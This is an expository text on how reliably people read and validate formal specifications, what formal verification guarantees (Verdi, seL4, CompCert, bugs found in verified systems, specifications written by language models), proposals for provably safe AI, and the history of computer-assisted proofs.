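Most systems have much narrower goals than a superintelligence would, and engineers can often write those goals as formal specifications. Someone must then read the specification and judge whether it allows only what people want. Robotics researchers often recommend formal specifications for this kind of checking because every symbol has an exact meaning, so a reader can in principle translate any formula into English. In experiments, however, even trained readers make many mistakes and are often confident when they are wrong.

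### Always, eventually and until

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. For example, an engineer can use it to specify that a program that locks a file will eventually release it. In *linear temporal logic*, a widely used version, a formula describes an endless sequence of moments.

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
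| always x | x holds now and at every later moment |
| eventually x | x holds now or at some later moment |
| next x | x holds at the next moment |
| x until y | y holds now or at some later moment, and x holds at every moment before that |

Suppose that a red light should come on exactly once, at any time. Someone might write:

eventually (red is on, and next always red is off)

This looks right, but it is also true of the following sequence, in which the light comes on twice.

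| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | off | on | off | on | off |

The light is on at moment 4 and always off from moment 5, so the formula is satisfied. A reader who takes "eventually" to mean "the first time the light comes on" will miss this. A correct version is "red is off until (red is on, and next always red is off)", which rules out any earlier flash.

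Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave this task to people who had learned the logic. Four answers from researchers and 15 from students contained this kind of mistake. The project began after two team members attended a talk in which a roboticist made an error while introducing the logic, and neither the roboticist nor the audience noticed.

Students also misread "until". Many thought that "red until green" allows red to stay on forever without green ever coming on, which the definition rules out. Half of the 57 students in one survey made this mistake, as did nine of the 11 in another. Others thought that red must go off when green comes on, although the definition allows both lights to be on together.

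People made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. When they translated formulas into English, students got 23 or 24 per cent wrong, depending on the survey, and researchers got 15 per cent wrong. When they translated English into formulas, students got 47 per cent wrong and researchers 28 per cent. The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". Without it, a formula for "if red is on, blue is on" applies only to the first moment, and the lights can do anything afterwards.

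### Checking a robot's instructions

Someone who can translate a formula may still be unable to validate it, because validation requires thinking about everything the formula allows. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. The specifications were in *signal temporal logic*, which can express measured quantities and time limits. For example, a formula can require an agent to come within two squares of a flag at some point in the next ten steps.

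Each participant judged 30 specifications for the blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. Participants chose one of three answers for each specification: every plan that meets it wins, some plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it. Suppose a specification requires blue to fetch the flag and return, but not to avoid a red agent near the route. Many plans that meet this specification win, but blue could also walk into the red agent and lose, so the specification is invalid.

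On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the specifications correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give about 33 per cent, and answering "valid" every time would give about 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants tended to approve specifications. They were right more often than wrong about valid ones, but the reverse was true for ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This strategy, a form of satisficing, works badly here because a single losing plan makes the specification invalid. They found a similar weakness when they reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants had more trouble recognising that a sequence broke a formula than that it satisfied one.

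Siu and colleagues showed participants some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Formula length and nesting depth had no significant effect either, although there was a slight trend towards more mistakes on more complex formulas.

People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Participants were only very slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. The 13 who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were very confident, with no detectable difference in confidence between their right and wrong answers. People seem to overrate their understanding of formulas, much as Rozenblit and Keil found they do with household devices.

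Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic. Three cited relevant social science, but none reported testing whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the specifications. The claim may still be true of some readers and some formulas.

### Making people look for counterexamples

If people approve bad specifications because they stop searching too soon, making them search longer might help. In *STL*, a follow-up study, Hurley, Paleja, Siu and colleagues (2024) tried this with 55 people and a similar game. The blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. One group only judged the specifications. The other two had to draw three routes that met a specification and won before calling it valid, or one route that met it and lost before calling it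 invalid. For one of these two groups, software also checked whether each route met the specification.

The group that drew no routes scored 62 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the group that drew them without feedback and 67 per cent for the group that drew them with feedback. These differences were not statistically significant. The overall average was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten points. It also lasted only one session, while most studies that find large benefits from this kind of active learning follow students for a term or more.

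The improvement from 45 to 65 per cent between the two experiments is also misleading, because the tasks differed in several ways.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols in each specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| People excluded for giving up | none reported | 8 |
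| Average score | 45% | 65% |

Participants beat random guessing by about 12 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. Longer formulas may have made the second task harder, but excluding people who gave up probably raised the average. Hurley and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the tendency to approve may depend on the task.

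Participants who drew routes without feedback broke the specification in 34 per cent of their routes, so some had misread it. But when a specification was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than those who rejected it. They could follow the formula and still miss a plan that obeyed it but lost. One participant described a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program test relies on the same kind of search for failures that the specification allows.

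### Everyday reasoning about formal notation

People also make these mistakes outside temporal logic. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, reports on four experiments from the 1990s with 120 people who knew Z, a notation that describes a program's data and operations using logic and sets. The participants included academic staff, students and software professionals. They worked without time pressure and chose among four possible conclusions.

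In one task, Vinter and colleagues gave participants a specification with the rule that if the shape is a circle, the colour afterwards is not blue. Participants were told that the colour afterwards was not blue and asked what followed about the shape. Nothing follows, because a square might also produce a colour other than blue. On problems of this form, up to 45 per cent of participants drew a conclusion anyway. People make the same mistake in ordinary language, where "if you finish your homework, you can go out" usually suggests that you can't go out otherwise. Vinter and colleagues also found signs of *matching bias*, a tendency to treat information as relevant because it uses the same terms as the rule.

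Participants got 79 per cent of these "if" problems right when the problems were about shapes and colours, and 90 per cent when they were about realistic systems such as a library database. But on many tasks in the other experiments, people given abstract problems did better. Expertise in Z was the best predictor of correct reasoning about "if", which suggests that experience helps people set everyday habits aside. It could also mean that people who reason well are more likely to become experts.

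Often, several participants made the same mistake, and in a pilot study everyone mistranslated one piece of a specification in the same way. Reviewers who share a habit of reasoning may both approve the same error, so adding a second reviewer may help less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Vinter and colleagues warn that peer review may overlook such errors.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, obtained somewhat more favourable results from 25 students near the end of a course on Z. The students answered 89 per cent of questions about mathematical symbols correctly and 79 per cent of questions about "if" statements. They did worse when one "if" statement contained another (66 per cent) and when an operation was incomplete (63 per cent). An incomplete operation doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. For example, a specification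 for adding an item might cover only some of the possible cases. The students could read most of what was written, but they had more difficulty with the consequences of what was missing. Many faulty specifications also go wrong by leaving something out, as with the prime-number program that could set its flag to 2.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

Since people often miss important cases, software could find the cases for them. Prasad, Austen and colleagues describe one such tool from 2026, called Pick, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. The user describes what they want in English, and a language model proposes several formal versions, usually about four. Pick then finds concrete cases on which the versions differ. The user accepts or rejects each case, or marks it as unsure.

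Suppose one candidate is the faulty formula for the red light and another is the correct one. Pick could show the user a sequence in which the light comes on twice. A user who wants it to come on once rejects the sequence, which counts as a vote against the faulty formula. Pick drops a candidate after two votes against it. To win, a candidate must also accept cases that the user has accepted, so it can't win just because the user rejected its rivals. If no candidate remains, the user learns that either the candidates or their own answers need rechecking.

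Prasad and colleagues first tested Pick on *regular expressions* (patterns that describe which strings of text are acceptable) and access-control policies (rules about who may do what with a file or device). They recruited people online who had programming experience and put 50 in each group. One group chose directly from the list of candidates. The other two judged examples, one with the list in view and one without it. The table shows the percentage who reached the right result.

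| Problem | Chose from the list | Judged examples, list shown | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with b in every even position | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Valid 24-hour times | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Valid dates | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Valid variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Access to accounting documents | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Access to student grades | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Access to servers and firewalls | 46 | 60 | 64 |

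On five of the seven problems, at least one of the groups that judged examples did significantly better than the group that chose from the list. In the first problem, the most popular wrong choice accepted only words with an even number of letters. It correctly accepts "abab" but wrongly rejects "aba", and a reader can easily forget to try a word of odd length. In the dates problem, every candidate was wrong, so the right response was to reject them all. Most people who read the patterns picked one anyway. Of the 13 people in that group who regularly used regular expressions, none got both of these problems right.

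For temporal logic, Prasad and colleagues used faulty formulas that trained people had written in earlier surveys. Their participants, most of whom were probably new to the logic, saw sequences of coloured lights instead of formulas. They reached the right formula 56 per cent of the time, whereas the trained people in the earlier surveys had written a correct one 43 or 44 per cent of the time. The comparison was not randomised, and the tasks differed because Pick's candidates always included a correct formula, while the trained people had to write their own. The participants using Pick were clearly ahead on only one of the three problems, which described a light that comes on exactly once. Even so, it is striking that people could choose a specification this well without reading it.

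Pick looks for disagreements between candidates, so it may not reveal a mistake that they all share. If every candidate for the box-carrying robot left out the vase, no disagreement would alert the owner to the omission. Users also have to judge the examples correctly, and between 16 and 42 per cent of those who judged examples in the seven problems still ended up with a wrong result. The method works best when each example is small enough to judge at a glance. It also needs a formal language in which software can compare any two specifications, and software cannot do this for programs in general.

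### A limit on ability or a poor interface?

None of these experiments shows a fixed cap on how well people can read specifications. To find one, researchers would have to give people long training and good tools and see where they stopped improving. Most participants had a single session, and many had never seen the notation before. In the study by Siu and colleagues, only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, and only seven did in the follow-up. Greenman and colleagues tested 29 researchers, but only on isolated formulas and without the software they might use at work.

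Limited working memory could explain some of the mistakes, but the evidence is weak. If it did, we would expect more mistakes on longer and more deeply nested formulas, but neither experiment with signal temporal logic found a significant effect of this kind. However, the students of Z did have trouble with one "if" inside another, and the specifications in the robot experiments may have varied too little in difficulty to show an effect.

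Other mistakes come more directly from a poor interface. One tool in the surveys by Greenman and colleagues used the word "after" for "next". Students wrote phrases such as "red after not red", as they would in English, and the tool treated the space before "after" as "and", so it accepted a formula with the wrong meaning without warning them. The people responsible for the underlying language agreed to make this an error. But putting formulas into English didn't make people significantly better at checking them, so a more familiar presentation is not enough. Pick seems to help because it finds revealing cases for people, who then only have to judge what they want in each one.

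We don't know how far these results apply to professional work. Engineers know their own systems, have more time and may lose their jobs if they approve a dangerous specification, so they may check more carefully than volunteers earning 67 cents for a correct answer. But their specifications are usually much longer, and nobody can tell them exactly what counts as success. Until someone tests engineers on their own systems, a person's confident approval of a formula is weak evidence that it allows only what people want.

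## What does formal verification take over from people, and what does it leave them?

Once people have settled on a formal specification, software can check a proof that a program meets it in every case, including cases nobody has imagined. This relieves people of a kind of reasoning they do badly. They remain responsible for the specification and the proof's other assumptions.

### From a specification to a guarantee

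Verdi is a framework for building verified programs that run on several computers. Its developers used it to write a server program that keeps copies of the same data on several machines, so the service continues if one crashes. The machines coordinate by following Raft, a published set of rules for exchanging messages. Messages may arrive late, out of order or not at all, and any machine may stop at any moment. Ten messages can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders, so nobody can check such a program by imagining every order.

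The specification is much simpler than the program. It requires *linearizability*, which means roughly that clients get answers they could have got from a single server handling one request at a time. To prove that the program meets this specification, the developers had to find *invariants*, statements that are true at the start and stay true whatever the program does.

The servers in Raft elect a leader for each numbered round, and two leaders in the same round could give conflicting orders. Suppose there are five servers and a candidate needs three votes to win. Two winners would need six votes, so at least one server would have to vote twice. The developers therefore only need to prove that no server votes for two candidates in the same round. This is true before anyone has voted. For each kind of step a server can take, such as receiving a request for its vote or restarting after a crash,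 they then prove that if no server has voted twice in a round before the step, none has done so after it. It follows that no server votes twice in a round after any number of steps in any order, and the developers only had to examine a few kinds of step.

A proof assistant, then called Coq and now Rocq, checks all this reasoning. It also translates the verified program into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and the OCaml compiler turns the result into machine instructions. Unverified code called the *shim layer* connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

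The guarantee depends on this connecting code. A server saves its vote to disk so that it can recover the vote after a crash, and the proof assumes that it will read back what it saved. If it reads back something else, it may vote twice, and the proof no longer rules out two leaders.

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct but has not been proved correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides it into the specification, the verification tools, and the software and hardware that the program runs on. Verdi's trusted computing base contains the following.

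| Trusted part | What has to be true of it |
|---|---|
| Specification | It rules out the behaviour that users would reject |
| Assumptions about the surroundings | The network and the disk behave as the proof assumes |
| Proof assistant | It rejects every invalid proof |
| Translator, OCaml compiler and build scripts | They preserve the meaning of the verified program |
| Shim layer | It does what the verified code expects |
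| Libraries, operating system and hardware | They work as documented |

### Two large proofs

Engineers have verified some substantial programs this way, including seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the part that controls what every other program may do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and his colleagues completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code meet a formal specification of the kernel's behaviour. The proof took about 11 person-years, plus nine for tools and methods that later projects could reuse, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. The original proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct.

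CompCert, a C compiler developed by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy, can remove one of these assumptions. Leroy proved that any compiled program CompCert produces behaves as its C code prescribes, except where the language leaves the code's meaning undefined. By 2009 the project had taken about three person-years.

A team at the University of Utah tested the result in 2011. They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and checked whether the compiled versions gave different results. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. CompCert's errors came from parts that Leroy's proof did not cover. After developers fixed these, the team found no more wrong code from CompCert in about six years of processor time.

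The team also found a gap in CompCert's mathematical description of one processor. One of the processor's instructions has room for only a 16-bit number, but whoever wrote the description left out this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction that did not exist, even though its proof was valid. Another program caught the error before it did any harm.

These proofs show that a few specialists can establish facts about a program that no amount of careful reading or testing could. The effort required for the seL4 proof also shows why most software has no such proof. This resource limit is severe for a company whose program changes every week.

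### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca's team studied what goes wrong in practice in Verdi and two similar verified research systems, IronFleet and Chapar. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and tried out bugs known from other software. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs, of which two were in specifications, three in verification tools and 11 in the shim layers. They also looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols but found none.

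Many of the shim-layer bugs came from a false assumption about the network. Verdi's server was written as if the operating system would always deliver a client's request in one piece. When only part of a request arrived, the server crashed trying to parse it. In another case, a client could put a line break and a second request inside the name of an item it requested. The server treated this as two requests, and later clients received the responses to each other's requests.

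Chapar's developers had proved that it provides *causal consistency*, which means that nobody sees an effect without its cause. A bug broke this property. Suppose one client stores "none" under the heading "question", then replaces it with a real question. A second client reads the question and stores an answer elsewhere. If the network then delivers the first client's original message again, the buggy server reapplies the old update, so a third client can see the answer but find "none" where the question should be. The algorithm depended on a reliable network, but the servers communicated by a method that can lose or repeat messages.

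One of the specification bugs was an omission like those in the sorting examples. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a program could pass even if it added two to a counter when the network repeated a request to add one. Two of the bugs in verification tools could lead the tools to approve incorrect programs. One occurred when the tools used incompatible libraries, and the other when the operating system interrupted them.

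Protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to get right, and when Fonseca and colleagues looked at known bugs in mature systems without proofs, they found many in the protocols themselves. They did not search those systems in the same way as the verified ones, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems in eight months is good evidence that the proofs worked.

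The verified systems still had bugs, but proof had reduced how much people needed to search to find them. The specifications, shim layers and scripts that still needed checking came to a few hundred lines for a typical component, which a person can read carefully. They were a tiny part of a trusted computing base that includes a whole operating system. Fonseca's team built a set of tests aimed at these parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

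The evidence comes from only three research prototypes. The team also concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have undercounted the bugs in other trusted parts. But avoiding the errors it found did not require exceptional intelligence. Programmers knew that networks repeat messages and deliver requests in pieces, but nobody had checked that the verified code and the code around it relied on the same assumptions.

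### When language models write the specification

A proof assistant checks every proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it, so people can use a proof from a language model without trusting the model. If models can produce proofs with little human work, verification may no longer typically take years of work, as it did for seL4. But many developers now ask a model to write the program, the specification and the proof together, and the proof cannot show that the specification is the right one.

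*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examines what "verified" means in such a case. The researchers reproduced an existing method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and software translates the program into Python. They ran the method ten times on each of 164 small programming problems. The verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1 per cent.

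A Dafny program can include *postconditions*, which state what must be true of the output. Only 5.3 per cent of the accepted programs had any, and in 1.9 per cent a postcondition referred to a named definition in a separate specification, the arrangement the researchers were looking for. Most of the others contained examples of correct behaviour, but Dafny assumes such examples are true while verifying and checks them only when the program runs. Dafny had therefore proved, for example, that these programs would eventually stop, but not that their answers would be right.

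About 93 per cent of the programs passed ordinary tests, so most of the answers were right, and the verifier had made no mistake. But the figure of 99.1 per cent was misleading, because someone could easily read it as the share of programs proved to do what the user asked.

The figure of 1.9 per cent can mislead too. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. A programmer who writes "the result is twice the input" directly into the program has stated a meaningful condition, but it fails their check because it refers to no named definition. A postcondition that does refer to one would pass even if the definition were true of every possible output. Their caution applies to the 3.4 per cent of accepted programs that had a postcondition without such a reference. The remaining 94.7 per cent had no postcondition to assess.

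The researchers' own system also rejects any component without the reference. On two sets of Rust programming problems, 11 and 15 per cent of its fully verified programs still failed tests withheld from the system. Possible causes include faulty specifications, translation errors and errors in the tests. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list would be faulty if it required only that the result be at least 0, because it would accept 0 as the answer for [5, 3, 7].

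A verified program can pass its tests even when its specification is weak. On the harder of the two sets, 1,316 verified programs passed. The researchers then checked each program's specification directly, partly by turning its postcondition into a small program and testing whether it accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 of the specifications, or 41 per cent, passed all the checks. In many of the other cases, the model had apparently written a correct program but had not correctly specified what it should do.

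A specification can also fail through its *precondition*, which says which inputs the program must handle. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct test output and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition excluded all the inputs users needed. A program could meet this specification and do anything with those inputs. The researchers built the example to expose a blind spot in common tests, and it does not show how often language models make this mistake.

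### Specifications copied from faulty programs

If a specification merely restates the program, verification will succeed even when both are wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether language models write such specifications. They collected 1,403 human-written programs from programming contests, 903 of them incorrect. They gave three models each program and its contest requirement, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification.

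If a specification matches the requirement, verification should fail when the program is incorrect. For each model, only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a specification that the study classed as faithful. Many of the others contained errors in notation, misstated the requirement or were too complicated to classify.

The verifier approved an incorrect program in 185 of the 2,709 attempts, or about 7 per cent. In 74 of these cases, the specification was too weak to reveal the error. In the other 111, the specification matched the faulty program instead of the requirement. The classification was automatic and agreed only moderately with human judgement, so these numbers are approximate. The models might have done better with extended reasoning, which was turned off in the study.

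A specification that copies the program can be easier to verify, as one of the correct programs shows. The task was to count the cells in a diamond on a grid. The smallest diamond is a single cell, and each larger one adds every cell that shares a side with the one before. The program used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When a model was given only the program, it wrote a specification containing the same formula, and the verifier approved it immediately. When the model was also given the requirement, its specification described how each diamond grows from the previous one. This was closer to the contest's requirement, but the verifier could not prove that it gave the same numbers as the formula.

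Across the three models, the verifier approved 23 per cent of specifications for correct programs when the models saw only the program, and 18 per cent when they also saw the requirement. Judging the methods by the number of approvals would therefore favour the one that ignored what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues also let the models revise their specifications after seeing the verifier's response, but this raised the success rate on incorrect programs only from 25 to 29 per cent. A failed verification can mean that either the program or the specification is wrong, and the response does not show which to change.

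Measuring how well models write specifications is hard because someone has to decide what counts as a good one. For *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts spent several person-weeks writing and reviewing 164 specifications as a standard of comparison. Six language models, the newest from late 2025, then wrote their own. The researchers counted a specification as successful if a model could prove that the specification accepted all the correct examples and could not prove that it accepted any wrong ones. The six models' scores ranged from 1 to 28 per cent.

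These scores probably understate the models' ability to write specifications. In the same kind of test on the experts' specifications, the best model could prove for only 30 per cent of them that all the correct examples were acceptable. The low scores therefore reflect the models' difficulty in constructing proofs as well as any flaws in their specifications. Newer models may be better at writing both.

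### Only the user knows

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that checking specifications is now the main obstacle to reliable software from AI. A user who asks a model to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that repeats. Either version can be specified exactly and programmed correctly, but only the user can say which one they meant.

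Software can still find some faults in a specification without consulting the user, provided somebody supplies examples with correct outputs. It changes an output and checks whether the specification rejects the change. In one of Lahiri's examples, a model wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements shared by two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had called this specification strong, but it accepts an empty result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. The software found this fault, which the experts had missed and which is almost the same as the one Bob exploited in the sorting example.

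Software can choose useful questions to ask when only the user can answer them. TiCoder, for example, asks the user to judge outputs on which candidate programs disagree, much as Pick does with formal specifications. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent when they used TiCoder. However, the study was small and used short benchmark problems.

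An incomplete specification can also be useful. Postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of several hundred real bugs from large Java projects, including some that an older automatic tool had missed. These conditions help as extra tests, but a developer who treats them as a complete account of what the program should do may stop looking for the bugs they miss.

### Guarantees about the physical world

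In all these cases the specification describes what software does, such as the output of a program or the messages between servers. In 2024, a group of AI researchers proposed extending formal guarantees to AI systems' effects on the world. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate, and other people can check this proof.

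Suppose the owner of the box-carrying robot wants a guarantee that it will never be moving when it reaches a person. The robot travels at 2 metres per second, can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, and brakes as soon as it detects somebody 3 metres away. According to the world model, nobody walks faster than 1.5 metres per second. The robot needs one second and 1 metre to stop. In that second a person walking towards it covers at most 1.5 metres, so the two are still at least half a metre apart. The proof covers every route the robot might take. But if the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well, the robot needs two seconds and 2 metres to stop, while the person can walk 3 metres in that time, so the robot may hit them even though the proof is valid.

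The programmer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing tool, argues in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone who proves a system safe according to a world model must still persuade others that the model is close enough to reality. He thinks this only moves the problem, and would prefer people to spend the time working out directly what might go wrong. Other critics note that proving a Mars lander's software correct does not prove that the lander will reach the surface safely.

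The objection is strongest for systems that nobody can model well. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro have proposed machines that make DNA only if it is proven safe. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require about a thousand years of progress in biology, since researchers do not know what much of the material in human cells does. In 2022, a team at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a very simple bacterial cell, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

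Supporters reply that their goal is more modest than the one critics attack. They want a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a chip that stops working outside a permitted area. A proof about known pathogens does not require a model of the human body, because the machine only has to compare the DNA sequence it receives with a list. Whether its software does so correctly is an ordinary question about a program.

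This reply is good, but it leaves people much of the work. Biologists must decide which sequences belong on the list, and a dangerous sequence that nobody has thought of will pass the check. Someone must also inspect the hardware to establish that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden way to bypass the check. Inspecting hardware is much harder than checking a proof.

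Critics also sometimes assume that a proof about a physical system requires a complete simulation of it. Supporters give the example of a weight on an ideal spring. If the weight has mass m and speed v, the spring has stiffness k, and x is the distance from the resting position, the total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 20 centimetres of its resting position forever. Nobody has to calculate where it will be at any particular moment. Like the rule that no server votes twice, the conserved energy covers endlessly many cases at once. The bound fails, however, if somebody pushes the weight, and critics doubt that anyone will find an equally convenient quantity for a brain or a large neural network.

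Hatfield-Dodds also considers neural networks intractable because even a small modern one contains billions of numbers, and computers round the results of calculations with them. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not apply to the network that actually runs. Supporters of formal verification would often avoid analysing the network. They would instead require an AI system to prove that each design or action it proposes obeys fixed rules. A small trusted program would check the proof and reject any proposal without a valid one. Rice's theorem does not rule out this approach.

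Such a checker can enforce only the rules somebody has written. Engineers can state and prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions. It is far harder to prove that a program connected to the internet will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database. A sequence of ordinary requests might trigger the fault, so the specification would have to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones on machines the engineers have never seen. A program could be fully proven to do what its owner wants and still do damage elsewhere.

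Both sides can therefore be right about different specifications. A proof can give strong assurance about a device with a narrow job and a well-understood mechanism. A trustworthy proof that an AI system will not harm people is much less likely, because it would need a specification of harm and a model of nearly everything the system might affect. Hatfield-Dodds wants verification to be one safety method among several. He welcomes AI tools that write verified software but doubts that such software can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

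Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the wider idea into practice through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. The original plan included a common language and platform in which people could write world models and specifications and check proofs, and a separate machine-learning project to develop AI that could use both. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning project because commercial AI models were improving so quickly that it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without it.

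The programme has since changed its director, and in May 2026 ARIA narrowed its focus to formal verification tools and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA says it is also spending £22 million on eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices. Engineers can already describe these systems exactly, so the projects can make progress without a mathematical model of human beings. The programme's longer-term aims still include balancing electricity grids and designing clinical trials, for which somebody will have to supply a world model and show that it is good enough.

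## Can people rely on a proof or an answer they cannot follow?

When a proof assistant confirms that a program meets its specification, people usually rely on the result without reading the proof. Mathematicians have argued about whether this is acceptable since the 1970s, when the four color theorem became the first major theorem to be proved with a computer's help.

### The four-colour theorem

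According to the *four-colour theorem*, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. The barrister Alfred Kempe published a short proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake that invalidated it.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the four colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. Working largely by hand, they showed that it must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used a computer for more than a thousand hours to confirm that a map with any of these arrangements needs only four colours if every smaller map does. Every map smaller than the smallest exception needs only four colours, so the exception would need only four as well. This is a contradiction,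 so no map needs five.

A *surveyable proof* is one that a competent person can read through and check as a whole. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected proofs to be surveyable, and that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon so much that they accept results they cannot check because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that accepting the computer's work was similar, except that people have good evidence that computers are reliable. He concluded that if the theorem counts as proved, mathematicians now rely partly on a kind of experiment, and the concept of proof has changed.

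Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that traditional proofs also contain calculations, and that anyone who accepts these already relies on evidence that whoever did them is reliable. These replies are convincing, because surveying is fallible too. Kempe's readers could follow every line of his proof and still missed the mistake. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found a significant error in a part of Appel and Haken's proof that they had worked out by hand, and they corrected it. But Tymoczko was right that the evidence had changed, since someone who doubts a computation has to investigate the program and the machine instead of rereading the proof.

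Georges Gonthier made that investigation much easier in 2005. He completed a version of the proof that the proof assistant Coq could check in full, including the parts that people had done by hand. People then had to trust Coq's small checking program, but no longer the programs written specially for the theorem.

### Referees who ran out of energy

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which was done by his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

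The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of 12 referees. After about four years, the panel's leader reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees would never be able to, because they had run out of energy. The journal still published the paper.

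Hales wanted more than 99 per cent certainty, so from 2003 to 2014 he led a project to rewrite the entire proof in a form that proof assistants could check. Checking one set of inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. During the project, he and his colleagues published corrections to the original text. Readers still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches Kepler's conjecture, but its statement and definitions are far shorter than the proof.

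### Trust and understanding

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a proof only after colleagues have discussed it, simplified it and used it in their own work, which tends to expose errors. Most of the roughly 200,000 theorems then published each year never received this attention. The three expected that proofs about programs would never earn the same trust, because such proofs are long and dull and nobody would read them.

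Critics who argued that proofs need human readers underestimated proof assistants. The referees for the proof of the Kepler conjecture gave up on checking it, but proof assistants later checked all of it. Most of the bugs that researchers found in verified systems were outside the verified code. Specifications and the statements of theorems, however, still need critical readers.

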